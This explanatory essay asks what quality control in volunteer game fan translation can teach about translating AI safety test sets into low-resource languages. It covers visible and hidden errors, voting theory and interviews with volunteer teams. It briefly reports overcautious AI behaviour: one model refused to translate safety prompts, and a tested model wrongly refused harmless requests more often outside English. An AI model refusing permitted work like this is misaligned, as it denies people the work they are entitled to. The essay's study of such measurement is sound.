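# Volunteer translation of AI safety tests: what quality control in fan-translated games shows

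## Fan translation, crowd localisation and translated safety tests

Fan translation is the unpaid translation of a video game by its players, without a request from the company that owns the game. Players have done this since the early 1990s, mostly without professional training, and have developed their own routines for finding mistakes. Researchers who test AI systems now face a similar translation problem. They use a safety set, a fixed collection of prompts, to measure whether a language model gives harmful answers or wrongly refuses harmless requests. Most existing prompts were written in English, so somebody has to translate them before anyone can run the same test in Bengali or Persian.

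Paying professionals is one solution, but it is expensive. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026), a review of 37 test collections, mentions a project that paid between 19 and 54 US dollars an hour for transcreation into 28 languages. Transcreation means rewriting a text for another culture so that it keeps its purpose, even if the wording changes. Volunteers who organised themselves like game fans could be a much cheaper alternative if their work was good enough. There appears to be no published trial of this approach with safety prompts, so the case for it rests on evidence from games, other volunteer translation and audits of existing translated test sets.

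### Two ways for players to translate a game

Fan translation spread in the late 1990s with emulators, programs that let an ordinary computer run console games. A console game's text is stored inside its program file, so a fan team needs people who can extract and replace the text as well as people who can translate it. *Crowdsourced translation in indie game localization* (Capellini, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Geneva, describes an early team of three, with one person each for hacking, translating and script editing. A later team of twelve had eight people working on hacking and only three on translation. Teams usually release a patch, a file of changes that players apply to a copy of the original game.

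Fans most often translate a game because no official version exists in their language. Sometimes an official version exists, but fans think it is poor or dislike what the publisher cut. The owner has not agreed to the fan translation, so it is illegal or at best legally doubtful, though many owners tolerate it when they plan no version of their own. Because fan translators work without the owner's agreement, they can ignore a publisher's style rules and a ratings board's objections, but they also have no client who will send bad work back.

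Localisation is the games trade's word for translating and adapting a game for another market. In crowd localisation, the game's owner, or somebody acting for the owner, invites volunteers to do this, usually through an open call. The volunteers receive files ready for translation, so nobody has to hack the game, and the owner hopes to sell more copies. *Volunteer vs. Professional Community Translation in Video Game Localization* (Sarıgül and Ross, 2020) describes a large, ongoing example. Since 2010 the company behind Steam, an online shop for computer games, has invited its users to submit translations, and by 2020 they were working in 26 languages. Volunteers vote and comment on one another's suggestions, and moderators from each language community approve the final text. This is one form of volunteer pipeline, which in the following sections means the sequence of recruiting, translating,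 revising, testing and approving that unpaid translators' work passes through.

The owner does not have to manage the crowd directly. Capellini studied an independent game with more than 40,000 words of text, for which a community project manager posted the open call on the developer's behalf. Other studios hire a contractor. In *How to translate a game with its fans*, the localisation company Inlingo describes a Swedish studio that asked it to edit fan translations of a game into 14 languages and correct mistranslations. Inlingo warns that without checking and editing, players would get "a slightly different game". The company sells that editing, so its warning is partly an advertisement, but the studio evidently thought the fans' text needed checking.

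Developers blur these categories. Capellini cites interviews from 2019 in which 26 of 35 game developers said they used fan translation and only one said crowdsourcing. Capellini suspects that many of them were calling work they had invited "fan translation". The difference matters for quality because invited volunteers work from clean files and may be able to ask the developer what an obscure line means, whereas an uninvited team has to work it out from the game.

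### Why English tests are not enough

People use language models in dozens of languages, but research on how safely the models respond has concentrated on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages is large and growing. One way to test a model's safety is red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. A red-team prompt tests whether a model can be made to respond harmfully.

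Neglect matters more because safe behaviour in English often does not carry over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models give unsafe responses much more often when a malicious prompt is in a lower-resource language. Mustafa and Wu cite a test in which prompts in low-resource languages drew harmful answers at about three times the rate of those in high-resource languages. The test consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages, so this much-repeated finding itself depends on the quality of the translations.

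Here, a low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language tools, however many speakers it has. Bengali often counts as low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers. Mustafa and Wu distinguish three shortages that the label tends to combine: too little text for training models, too few tests made for the language, and too few institutions and trained people to make them. The distinction matters when recruiting volunteers, because a Bengali project can draw on a very large pool of possible translators, while a project in a language with a few thousand speakers may not find a second person to check the first translator's work.

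AI companies have begun to pay attention to multilingual safety testing. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking dangers across languages. It cites an exercise in Singapore in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries probed models for stereotypes in regional languages and elicited over 1,000. Such exercises, which gather people who know the language and the culture, are still the exception. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, a 2026 position paper, describes safety work outside English as late and thin, with translated data and smaller pools of human raters. Mustafa and Wu found that translation from English was still the main way to produce test data, and that only 7 of the 27 safety collections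 in their review centred on low-resource languages.

### From an English prompt to a score

Real safety sets contain requests for help with serious harm, but a harmless stand-in shows the mechanics just as well. If stealing from the office biscuit tin were a serious crime, a safety set might contain the prompt "Explain how to empty the office biscuit tin without anyone noticing," and a safe model should refuse to help.

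The first step is translation, by a person or a machine. The translator has to keep the request exactly as harmful as it was, because softening or sharpening it would make the test easier or harder. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used language models to translate seven English test collections into 11 languages. In the pilot, one candidate model produced what looked like refusals to translate, apparently because its safety training led it to treat the text as a request.

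Next, the evaluator sends the translated prompt to the model under test, which normally answers in the same language. A person who reads the language can then decide whether the answer is harmful, but it is cheaper to use a judge model, a second language model that classifies the answer. Al Sahili and colleagues had their judge model compare each answer with the original English prompt. This protects the verdict from a confusing translation, but the judge never receives the prompt that the model under test actually answered.

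The last step is arithmetic. The evaluator divides the number of harmful answers by the number of harmful prompts:

harmful-response rate = (harmful answers ÷ harmful prompts) × 100%

Many papers call this figure the attack success rate. If a model gives harmful answers to 8 of 100 harmful prompts, its rate is 8%, and each prompt is worth one percentage point. Many safety sets also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "Explain how to empty the office biscuit tin before washing it". Evaluators count refusals of these requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

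The resulting scores can differ sharply between languages. Al Sahili and colleagues tested two small open models from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts from one collection in English and 69.5% of them in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused those prompts at fairly similar rates across languages, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. These differences probably arise mostly because the models behave worse outside English, but readers can't distinguish a weakness in the model from a fault in the translated prompt by the score alone.

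### Visible and hidden errors

Translation errors can be grouped by what a reader needs to notice them. A visible error can be noticed from the translation alone. If the translated biscuit prompt read like "Explain how to emtpy the office biscuit tin", any speaker of the language would spot the typo. They would also spot a line that the translator had left in English.

A hidden error shows only when someone compares the translation with the original. Suppose the translator misread one verb and wrote, in faultless Bengali, "Explain how to refill the office biscuit tin without anyone noticing." The model suggests coming in early with more biscuits, the judge finds the answer harmless, and the evaluator records a safe response to a dangerous request that the model never received.

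Translators have two standard ways of looking for hidden errors. Revision requires a second person who reads both languages well to check the translation against the original. Back-translation means translating the translation back into the original language, so that a test's English-speaking owner can compare the two English versions. In the biscuit case, the word "refill" would appear in the back-translation and reveal the mistake. But Al Sahili and colleagues, who ran a sample of their translations back through a separate translation system, point out that the second system adds errors of its own, so a good translation can appear worse than it is. A bad translation can also appear better than it is if the second translator guesses what a clumsy sentence was supposed to mean and writes it in tidy English.

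In their data, 274 prompts, 1.2% of those audited, passed the automatic format checks even though their text was still in English. A speaker of Thai or Hindi would have seen the problem immediately, but the process included no such reader. A language-detection program found the prompts later.

Hidden errors are much harder to count, and two other checks by Al Sahili and colleagues gave very different results. In the first, a judge model labelled every safety prompt as harmful or benign, seeing each version on its own. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation. The same judge matched the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, so an unknown part of that 6.7% comes from the judge's inconsistency. In the second check, the judge saw original and translation side by side and rated 99.6% of all translations, including mathematics problems,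 as faithful, but the team warns that such judges tend to be lenient. Determining how many errors there are would take people who read both languages, and the team did not yet have verified human assessments.

### A game's many readers and a test's few

Thousands of players read a popular game's translation line by line because they want to know what happens next, and they complain when it is bad. Sarıgül and Ross interviewed the moderator and one member of the Turkish volunteer team on Steam, who said that the team welcomes players' comments about mistakes and uses them to revise recent translations. Interviews with two insiders are limited evidence of how well this works, but players can keep reporting mistakes for as long as people play the game.

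Players can also catch some translation errors without knowing the original language. If a translated line tells the player to pull the red lever, but only the blue one opens the door, the player knows that something is wrong. Many other errors, such as a joke that has lost its point or a villain whose motives have changed, stay hidden because they don't affect what the player has to do.

A mistranslated test prompt causes no such trouble. The model answers the request to refill the biscuit tin fluently, the judge model assesses the answer, and the evaluator gets a percentage as usual. An evaluator can run the whole set automatically in a dozen languages without being able to read any of them. Speakers of those languages use the finished model but may never see the test. After the set is released, quite possibly no speaker of the language will read a given prompt again.

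Mustafa and Wu graded the 27 safety collections on how much they involved the communities whose languages they cover. Eight had no community involvement, 17 had some review by native speakers, and two involved speakers throughout. The grades are approximate, because a second rater who rescored a sample agreed only moderately with the first. Where a collection contains translated prompts, its reviewers may be the only speakers who ever check them, and any mistake they miss goes into every score anyone later computes from the collection.

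## Theory: which errors review and voting can catch

Adding reviewers to a translation team removes errors quickly if each reviewer has a good chance of noticing them, and very slowly otherwise. Suppose that k reviewers check the same text independently, and that each catches any given error with probability d. One reviewer misses the error with probability 1 − d, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

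share of errors that survive = (1 − d)^k

Three reviewers who each catch half of the errors leave 12.5% of them, but three who each catch only 5% leave 86%.

### A text that reads well and is still wrong

In an example with invented numbers, a team translates 1,000 segments, the units translators work in, which are usually sentences or lines. The draft contains 70 visible errors and 30 hidden ones. Two volunteers read the translation without looking at the original, and each catches 80% of the visible errors. They also catch 5% of the hidden errors, because a wrong meaning occasionally makes a line odd enough for a reader to suspect a mistake. A bilingual reviser then compares the text with the original and catches 70% of the remaining hidden errors.

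| Stage | Visible errors left | Hidden errors left | Hidden share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| After two readers of the translation alone | 2.8 | 27.1 | 91% |
| After one bilingual reviser as well | 2.8 | 8.1 | 74% |

(The last row leaves out any visible errors that the reviser happens to fix.)

The two readers remove about 70 of the 100 errors, leaving roughly one visible error in every 350 segments. But 27 segments still have the wrong meaning, and about nine in ten of the remaining errors are hidden. Anyone who judged the translation by how smoothly it reads would think it much better than it is.

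The bilingual reviser removes 19 of those hidden errors. The team would need 24 more people who read only the translation to remove the same number.

International surveys already use this kind of check, because a mistranslated question can make one country's answers useless for comparison. Harkness, Dorer and Mohler (2016) describe how outside verifiers check translated questionnaires for the European Social Survey. The verifiers look for language mistakes, compare the translation with the source, and label each problem with a category such as "untranslated text" or "added information". Untranslated text is a visible error, while added information is usually hidden. The 70% in the example is a guess, and real revisers may do much better or worse.

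### When a majority is right

Volunteer teams also use votes to choose between translations, as Steam's translators do. The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, it concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under those conditions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right (counting only odd numbers of voters, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

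Suppose three volunteers vote on which of two readings of a line is correct, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five such voters the figure rises to 94.2%.

The same arithmetic works against the team when most people misunderstand a line. Take the prompt "How do I clean out the office biscuit tin without anyone noticing?" Here "clean out" means to take everything, but imagine that only 40% of the volunteers know this and the others think that the question is about washing the tin. Three voters now reach the right answer with probability:

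0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

That is 35.2%, which is worse than asking one volunteer at random. Five voters would be right only 31.7% of the time.

Any real text will contain both kinds of line. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more realistic version of the theorem, in which voters are usually more likely to be right than wrong but some cases mislead most of them. They concluded that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". If 90% of a text's lines were like the 80% example and 10% were like the biscuit tin, three voters would choose correctly on 84.2% of lines. Thousands of voters would get almost all of the easy lines right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong, so they could never do better than about 90%. Nobody could spot the misleading lines from the vote count either, because a result of 60% to 40% for washing the tin looks like a clear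 decision.

Voting can also waste a good translator's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that adding less competent members to a group can make its majority less reliable. Suppose one volunteer is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 81.6% of the time, so the team would do much better to let the strongest member decide, provided it knew who that was.

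### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Both the survival formula and Condorcet's theorem assume that people judge independently, an assumption Dietrich and Spiekermann call "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never communicate may still have the same evidence, language and methods, which push their votes in the same direction. For example, volunteers who learned English from the same textbook may all misread "clean out" in the same way.

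Shared misreadings make a second reviser less useful than the formula suggests. Suppose two revisers check a translation with 30 hidden errors, and each catches 70% of them on average. If every error were equally easy to catch, together they would leave 2.7. Suppose instead that 20 are careless slips, which each reviser catches 95% of the time, and 10 are misreadings that the revisers tend to share with the translator, which each catches only 20% of the time. Each reviser still catches 70% on average, but together they leave about 6.5 errors, nearly all of them shared misreadings. More revisers with the same background would mostly find slips that were already fixed.

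Deference has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which voters sometimes copy an "opinion leader". Suppose three volunteers are each right 80% of the time on their own, but two of them each copy the senior member on a random half of the lines. Their majority is then right 82.4% of the time. That is 2.4 percentage points better than one volunteer alone, compared with 9.6 points if all three voted independently.

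Translators may defer to one another. In their guidelines for international surveys, Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) warn that translators may hesitate to criticise a colleague's work. A volunteer who depends on the team for company and status may hesitate even more. Teams could reduce the problem by asking people to write down their judgements before they see anyone else's. A secret ballot would not help if voters had agreed beforehand to choose a wrong translation, as pranksters on Facebook once did.

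Reviewers can also inherit an error from a shared draft. Mohler and colleagues describe a 1985 case in which the German version of an international survey mistranslated a question about taking part in demonstrations. Austria reused the German translation, mistake included, and researchers could not compare either country's answers to that question with other countries' answers. Because Austria had reused the German text, the match between the two versions was no evidence that the translation was right.

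A machine translation could have the same effect on a volunteer team. If five volunteers all correct the same machine draft, and it mistranslates the biscuit theft as washing-up, each of them sees a fluent sentence and may have little reason to question it. Five volunteers who each translated the English sentence from scratch would be more likely to disagree, which would at least show the team which sentence to check.

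For this reason, Mohler and colleagues recommend that two or more translators each translate the text on their own, then meet to compare versions. This takes more work, which is a serious drawback for a language with few volunteers. When time or money is short, the guidelines allow translators to divide the text, ideally with a modest overlap. The overlap shows the team how differently its members translate, but it can't reveal mistakes in the parts that only one person translated.

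### What back-translation can and cannot catch

Back-translation works well when the translator has changed the meaning and the back-translator faithfully carries the change back into the original language. *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the "Protocolo de Avaliação Miofuncional Orofacial MBGR"* gives an example from the translation into English of a Brazilian protocol for examining the muscles of the face and mouth. The English version had "uncontrolled sneezing" for *espirros em salva*, which means sneezing in bursts. A back-translator who had not seen the original wrote *espirros sem controle*, "sneezing without control", and comparing this with the original exposed the mistake.

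In the same project, two people independently translated 1,618 pieces of the English text back into Portuguese. Their versions differed in 444 of them (about 27%), but most of the differences were only different wordings of the same meaning. An English-speaking owner comparing a back-translation with the original would see similar differences and might not be able to tell which ones mattered.

The back-translator must not know the original. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Survey Translation and Back Translation* warns that someone familiar with the study may unconsciously correct the translation while translating it back. This would be a particular risk in a small volunteer team whose members had already discussed the prompts.

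Even a back-translator who works blind can hide an error. Suppose the translator of the biscuit prompt chooses a verb that can only mean washing the inside of something. The back-translator, looking for natural English, writes "clean out". The back-translation matches the original word for word, so the test's owner approves a prompt that asks how to wash a tin.

Literal translations are especially likely to pass a back-translation check. If a translator renders "let the cat out of the bag" word for word in a language that has no such idiom, readers won't understand that somebody revealed a secret. A back-translator who also works word for word will still return the original English phrase, so the test's owner will see an exact match. Translating the idiom as "reveal the secret" would be better, but the back-translation would look less accurate.

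Translating a prompt back into English hides some faults because English has no way of showing them. Many languages have a formal and an informal word for "you", and a translator who picks the wrong one may make the prompt sound rude or absurdly stiff, but both words become "you" in English.

A translation can also be correct and still spoil a test. cApStAn, a company that checks translated tests and surveys, gives the example "How many sides does a hexagon have?" In some languages the correct word for a hexagon means "six-sided figure", so the translated question contains its own answer. A back-translator would reasonably write "hexagon", so the back-translation would not reveal the problem.

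The company has a commercial interest in selling other kinds of checks. One of its founders, Steve Dept, argues against relying on back-translation in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, and notes that Richard Brislin, who described the method in the 1970s, also described its shortcomings. But Behr provides independent evidence in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), which examined records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. Behr had additional people repeat the comparison between the original questions and the back-translations, and found that checkers were inconsistent about what they flagged. Native speakers also checked the actual translations. Their findings showed that back-translation had caught some real problems, but had also raised quite a number of false alarms and missed many problems.

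Mohler and colleagues no longer recommend back-translation and advise teams to examine the translation itself. Their advice makes particular sense where volunteers are scarce, because a back-translator has to read both languages and so could revise the translation directly. Back-translation does give the owner something to inspect personally, which may be useful when the owner has no other way to judge the volunteers' work, but it shouldn't replace revision.

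### Working out whom to trust

A majority vote gives a careless volunteer as much weight as an excellent one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rate even when nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene applied the method to errors in patient records, but it also suits volunteers who judge whether translated lines are faithful.

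The calculation can start by provisionally treating the majority's answer on each line as correct. It then compares each volunteer's answers with these provisional ones to estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake, such as passing a bad line or rejecting a good one. It uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer on every line, giving more weight to reliable volunteers. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version of the method, calls the error-rate estimate the M-step and the recalculation the E-step. The program repeats both steps, usually until the estimates barely change.

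The three volunteers who were right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time illustrate the benefit. Suppose the most accurate volunteer thinks the biscuit prompt is about theft, the other two think it is about washing, and both readings seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 if the prompt is about theft, and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 if it is about washing. The probability that theft is the right reading is therefore 0.152 ÷ (0.152 + 0.018), or about 89%, even though it lost the vote two to one.

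A team needs more than two volunteers to estimate such error rates from the votes alone. Suppose two volunteers mark every line as good or bad. Their marks can combine in four ways, and because the shares of the four combinations add up to 100%, they provide only three independent figures. That isn't enough to determine the five unknowns: how often each volunteer passes a bad line, how often each rejects a good one, and how many lines are bad. If the volunteers disagree on 10% of the lines, for example, one of them may be making all the mistakes, or each may be making half.

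With a third volunteer, there are seven independent figures and seven unknowns, so the calculation is possible if the volunteers do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. But no information is left over to test whether their mistakes are independent. If two of them share a misreading, the method is likely to treat their agreement as a sign of reliability and rate the third person, who was right, as less reliable.

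It is also hard to estimate how often a volunteer catches errors when a text contains few of them. The invented text of 1,000 segments had only 30 hidden errors, so the estimate would rest on about 30 lines even if the volunteer had checked the whole text. A team can get firmer estimates by mixing in lines whose correct answers it already knows, and this works even with one or two reviewers. But someone must first establish those answers, and in a language with only two or three available volunteers, it may have to be one of the people whose reliability is in question.

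## How volunteer game translators check their work: interviews and case studies

Volunteer game teams decide whom to trust by simpler methods than statistics. They test applicants, have experienced members approve other people's work, and play the translated game to see whether the text makes sense. Researchers have described three such teams in some detail: the Turkish volunteers on Steam, the crowd that translated the independent game *Finding Paradise*, and a group of Catalan players called Gaming.cat. Most of the evidence comes from asking the translators, so it shows which checks a team uses better than it shows how good the translations are.

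### How a Turkish line gets approved on Steam

Sarıgül (2020) registered as a volunteer to observe the process for a doctoral thesis, *Turkish Translation in the Steam Translation Server*. Applicants first have two hours to translate a test text, which may be a few sentences or several short paragraphs, and must leave the computer code in it untouched. Moderators for the language read the result, usually within a couple of weeks. Applicants who fail can try again, up to three attempts in all.

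A newcomer who passes the test can submit only 25 suggestions before a moderator has approved any. Once a moderator has approved all 25, the limit rises to 125. So if somebody passes by luck, a moderator has a chance to notice after at most 25 suggestions.

Volunteers choose what to translate. For each segment, the website shows the English text, any suggestions from other members, and a small glossary of the game's terms, which translators can extend. Members can propose a different translation, comment on an existing one, start a discussion about it or vote for it. A moderator then approves or declines the suggestion, and the translator can look up the decision.

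The Turkish team's moderator has also written a guide for new members. According to Sarıgül and Ross, it warns them about common mistakes in grammar, sentence structure and punctuation, explains which files to translate first, and recommends dictionaries and translation memories (programs that store earlier translations for reuse). A volunteer who follows this advice should make fewer visible errors and use terms more consistently, but could still misunderstand the English.

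In early 2020 the team had 219 active members. Its moderators removed people who usually contributed less than twice a year, so members could stay by contributing only about that often. Of the 81 Turkish volunteers on Steam whom Sarıgül surveyed in 2019, about 83% translated only once or a few times a year. They had little left to do, because volunteers had already translated 99% of the available text. Even so, the number of members is a poor guide to how many people will look at a new line.

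The moderator told Sarıgül and Ross that members accept a non-disclosure agreement when they register. They can ask an outside expert about a word or phrase but can't show them a longer passage. Elsewhere in the thesis, Sarıgül writes that only moderators have to accept such an agreement, so it is unclear whether all members do. Secrecy can make mistakes harder to catch, since an expert who sees a term on its own may approve a translation that is wrong in context.

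For Turkish, the moderator's approval is the last check before players see the text. Valve, the company that owns Steam, often has its own staff check languages with bigger markets, such as French or Chinese, but the moderator said it doesn't do this for Turkish. The team therefore does some of its checking after release. Its main project is *Dota 2*, an online game that Valve keeps updating. After each update, members play the game to look for mistakes and read other players' comments on the translation.

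Sometimes they find mistakes that have nothing to do with translation. The moderator recalled an update that had geographical errors in a map of Turkey and problems with symbols of Atatürk and the Ottoman Empire. These caused a small crisis among Turkish players, and the team reported the problems to Valve. The team also reviewed older Turkish text for *Dota 2* because members thought it had serious problems. Somebody had presumably approved that text too, so approval on Steam doesn't guarantee a good translation.

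### Votes for accuracy and votes for style

Of the 81 volunteers in Sarıgül's survey, 49 regularly voted on other members' suggestions and 32 had never done so. Among the voters, 21 said they looked for Turkish that was easy to understand and fitted the rest of the game. The other 28 said they looked for an accurate translation, although a few of them cared most about spelling and punctuation. So only about a third of the volunteers both voted and said they judged accuracy.

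The 21 who look for readable Turkish may still compare it with the English on the screen. If they don't, their votes reflect only style but could be mistaken for a check on meaning.

This matters more if moderators rely on the votes. Sarıgül points out that voting reduces moderators' workload, because they can approve suggestions that members have promoted and reject those that members dislike. The more moderators do this, the less their final approval adds to the vote.

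Some respondents complained that members abused the votes and comments to get their own translations approved faster. Only six people criticised the moderators or their decisions, so such abuse may be rare. Another respondent, asked about crowdsourced translation in general, complained about pasted machine translations that nobody proofread before approval.

Most volunteers do some checking before they submit a translation. When Sarıgül asked whom or what they consulted, 31 named moderators or Steam's administrators, 24 used dictionaries and other online sources, and 12 asked a friend or colleague who knew about languages or games. The remaining 14 consulted nobody. Asking for help works well when a translator is stuck on a difficult word but is less useful for unnoticed errors, because a volunteer who feels sure that "clean out" means "wash" has no reason to ask.

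Missing context makes such errors more likely. Eight respondents said their biggest difficulty was not knowing where in the game a line would appear. One of them watched videos of a game to find out what the text referred to.

### What a professional firm does differently

Sarıgül and Ross compared the Turkish volunteers with 23Studios, a localisation company in Istanbul. Nine of the company's translators worked on a game while three others only checked the text. Sarıgül identifies the game as *The Witcher 3: Wild Hunt*, a fantasy role-playing game with about 1.1 million words.

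The company's managers gave each mission to one translator so that the same person would handle that part of the story throughout. They prepared a glossary of more than 10,000 terms and gave the translators trailers, gameplay recordings, and confidential notes from the game's publisher about each character's past. Such notes would probably help a volunteer on Steam who is unsure what an isolated line means.

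Agreeing on a glossary can take a lot of work. The team spent almost a month looking for a Turkish equivalent of "witcher", an invented word in English, and settled on another invented word, *efsunger*. Using one term throughout the game keeps players from seeing several names for the same profession. But if a team chooses a wrong term, the mistake appears in every line that uses it, and readers have less reason to suspect an error because the text is consistent.

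After translation, the text went through three rounds of checks. The three editors corrected it, and translators sometimes proofread one another's work. Everyone on the project then played the game to see whether the text fitted on the screen and worked as intended. Finally, a Turkish-speaking freelancer in Poland checked it for the publisher. The company could object to the freelancer's changes if they made no sense in the game.

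Formal training doesn't explain the difference between the two teams. None of the three company employees Sarıgül interviewed had a translation degree, but the volunteer team's moderator did. One employee had studied city planning and another public management, and all three had earlier translated as volunteers. The company had money to pay people who did nothing but check, and a client who would check the text again. A volunteer moderator can ask members to reread each other's text but can't require it.

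The volunteers' one advantage was that they could keep correcting their work in response to players' comments. The company's employees said they did not change the text in response to players' criticism. The difference may be partly due to the games, since *Dota 2* changes all the time and *The Witcher 3* was complete when the company translated it. Players' wishes can also lead translators to use wording they don't think is best. The volunteers often left the names of weapons and objects in English because players already knew them, even when they believed they had found a good Turkish equivalent.

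These findings all come from two group interviews of about an hour each, one with two volunteers and one with three employees. The volunteers' moderator recommended the other volunteer, and the company's senior manager recruited the other two employees. All five had some reason to describe their procedures favourably. The thesis and the article draw on the same interviews, so their agreement adds no support.

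### Playing the translation of *Finding Paradise*

*Finding Paradise* had no entrance test, but its volunteers played the translated game before release. Capellini pieced together how the project worked from a questionnaire for the volunteers and an interview with the localisation manager, who belonged to an outside team called UNLOCTEAM. It had five stages:

1. The manager posted an open call on the game's public forum. It recommended playing the game first but did not require it. Volunteers joined by filling in a form with their contact details and language.
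2. The manager extracted the text from the game, split it into dialogue, interface and shop description, and put it into Smartcat, an online program for translators.
3. Volunteers translated and revised the text. Smartcat displayed each English segment beside its translation, and revisers could attach comments to a segment.
4. When a language was complete, the manager put the text back into the game and made a test version. Volunteers played it and corrected what they found, and the manager made another version. They repeated this as often as necessary.
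5. The manager prepared the final version and sent it to the developer's team.

The most skilled, dedicated or responsible volunteers in a language usually decided when its translation needed no more changes. Capellini does not mention an outside reader approving the text afterward. The developer received the finished game, but a tiny studio probably could not read all 18 completed translations.

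Twenty-four volunteers answered the questionnaire, about 27% of the roughly 89 known contributors. (A French team of unknown size worked separately.) Only 21% of respondents had academic training in translation, but 62% had some translation experience, paid or unpaid. Most had played the whole game before they started translating. Another 17% had neither played it nor watched anyone play, so they began with only the text for context.

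Of the 23 volunteers who described their tasks, 22 translated, 14 revised and 15 tested, and 12 did all three. Twelve revisers gave rough estimates of how much of the text they had revised, and the average was about 75%. Seven had revised everything, some of them more than once. Three had revised less than 40%, though their teammates may have covered the rest. Since most revisers also translated, some may have counted rereading their own work as revision. Rereading is a good habit, but a translator who misread the English the first time may well misread it again.

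One team used a shared spreadsheet instead of Smartcat. Someone wrote a first translation, and others commented on it and improved it. Once they were satisfied with a line, they filtered it out to concentrate on those that still needed work. Additional members then reviewed the result. This process deals with disagreements efficiently, but a line with an error that nobody questions will be filtered out early, along with the correct lines.

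Revision also depended on how many contributors a language had. Among the known teams, Korean had the most, with 17, while Czech, Danish, Hungarian and Japanese had two each. Polish had only one, so no teammate could revise the translation. The Polish text still went into the game, and players choosing a language from the menu could not have known that it had had fewer checks than the Korean one.

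Of the 15 volunteers who tested, 13 played the translated game from beginning to end. Testers spent about 18 hours playing on average, but that figure comes from only eight answers, which ranged from three hours to more than 40. Three people estimated how long the testing phase lasted, and their answers ranged from three weeks to four months.

Most of the technical problems that volunteers reported were ones a player would see. Some text ran outside its box, a few letters were too large, and a translated line still appeared in English. Three or four times, a translator accidentally changed a piece of code and the game crashed. Unlike most translation errors, these were easy to find, because the game crashed exactly when it reached the altered line.

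Wrong meanings would have been harder to notice, because *Finding Paradise* is mostly story, with only a few puzzles. A tester who read a mistranslated memory would probably keep playing. The only clue might be that the line didn't quite fit with something a character said an hour later.

Capellini did not assess the quality of the translations, but noted that the script contained many idioms and that some volunteers might not have known English well enough to translate them. Volunteers had also translated the previous game in the series, *To the Moon*, into French on their own initiative, and French players were overwhelmingly positive about the result. Their reaction is good evidence that the translation was enjoyable to read, but it doesn't show that the translation was accurate, because most of those players had presumably not compared it with the English.

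### Arguments about quality in a Catalan team

The members of Gaming.cat started translating games from English into Catalan on their own initiative. For *Guerrilla fan translation, language learning, and metalinguistic discussion in a Catalan-speaking community*, Vazquez-Calvo (2020) interviewed members online and observed the group's activity. The study's advantage over a questionnaire is that it includes the group's discussions about translations as well as what members said about them afterwards.

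The group has a hierarchy with set roles. When translators are unsure about something, they ask the others in a Telegram group chat and discuss it until they agree on a translation. Applicants send in a translation test, and the members debate how good it is.

Such a debate can catch errors that a vote would miss, because the one member who understands "clean out" can explain it and the others can look it up. But someone has to start the discussion, and people lower in the hierarchy may hesitate to contradict those above them.

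Vazquez-Calvo was mainly interested in how the members learned languages. They improved their English while translating, partly because they had to make sure they understood the original. Translators may therefore have known less English when they worked on their first games than on later ones, so a team would have good reason to revise its beginners' work especially carefully.

Members of a team can also disagree about what a good translation is. Vazquez-Calvo and Thorne (2022), in *Catalan Identity and Language Attitudes Through Fan Translation of Video Games*, found that Catalan fan translators favoured creative expressions and distinctive wording that signalled what Catalan is or ought to be. A lively Catalan idiom may suit a pirate in an adventure game, but in a red-team prompt it might make the request vaguer or more obvious than in English. A team that prized inventive Catalan might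 count this change as an improvement.

### Volunteers are often experienced translators

Most of these volunteers already had translation experience. Only 10 of the 81 respondents in Sarıgül's survey had a degree in translation, but 60 had done other volunteer translation before joining Steam's project. About a third had earned money from translating, for five years on average. (This share comes from the thesis's discussion; one of its tables reverses the paid and unpaid shares.) Nearly all had played games for more than ten years. In a well-known case of fan translation, a professional translator, Clyde Mandelin, led the team that produced the English version of the Japanese role-playing game *Mother 3*.

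These figures also have weaknesses. Only 37% of the volunteers Sarıgül contacted answered the survey, and experienced translators may have been keener to talk about their work. Respondents rated their own English, and 80 of the 81 considered it good, very good or native-level. Some of these ratings were probably accurate, since all the respondents had passed Steam's entrance test, but people usually don't know when they have misunderstood a phrase.

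A volunteer translation of a game may turn out well partly because a few team members have translated for years. A new team with the same glossary and voting buttons, but no such members, might do much worse. This is a particular concern for languages in which few people have had the chance to translate for pay.

### The errors each check can catch
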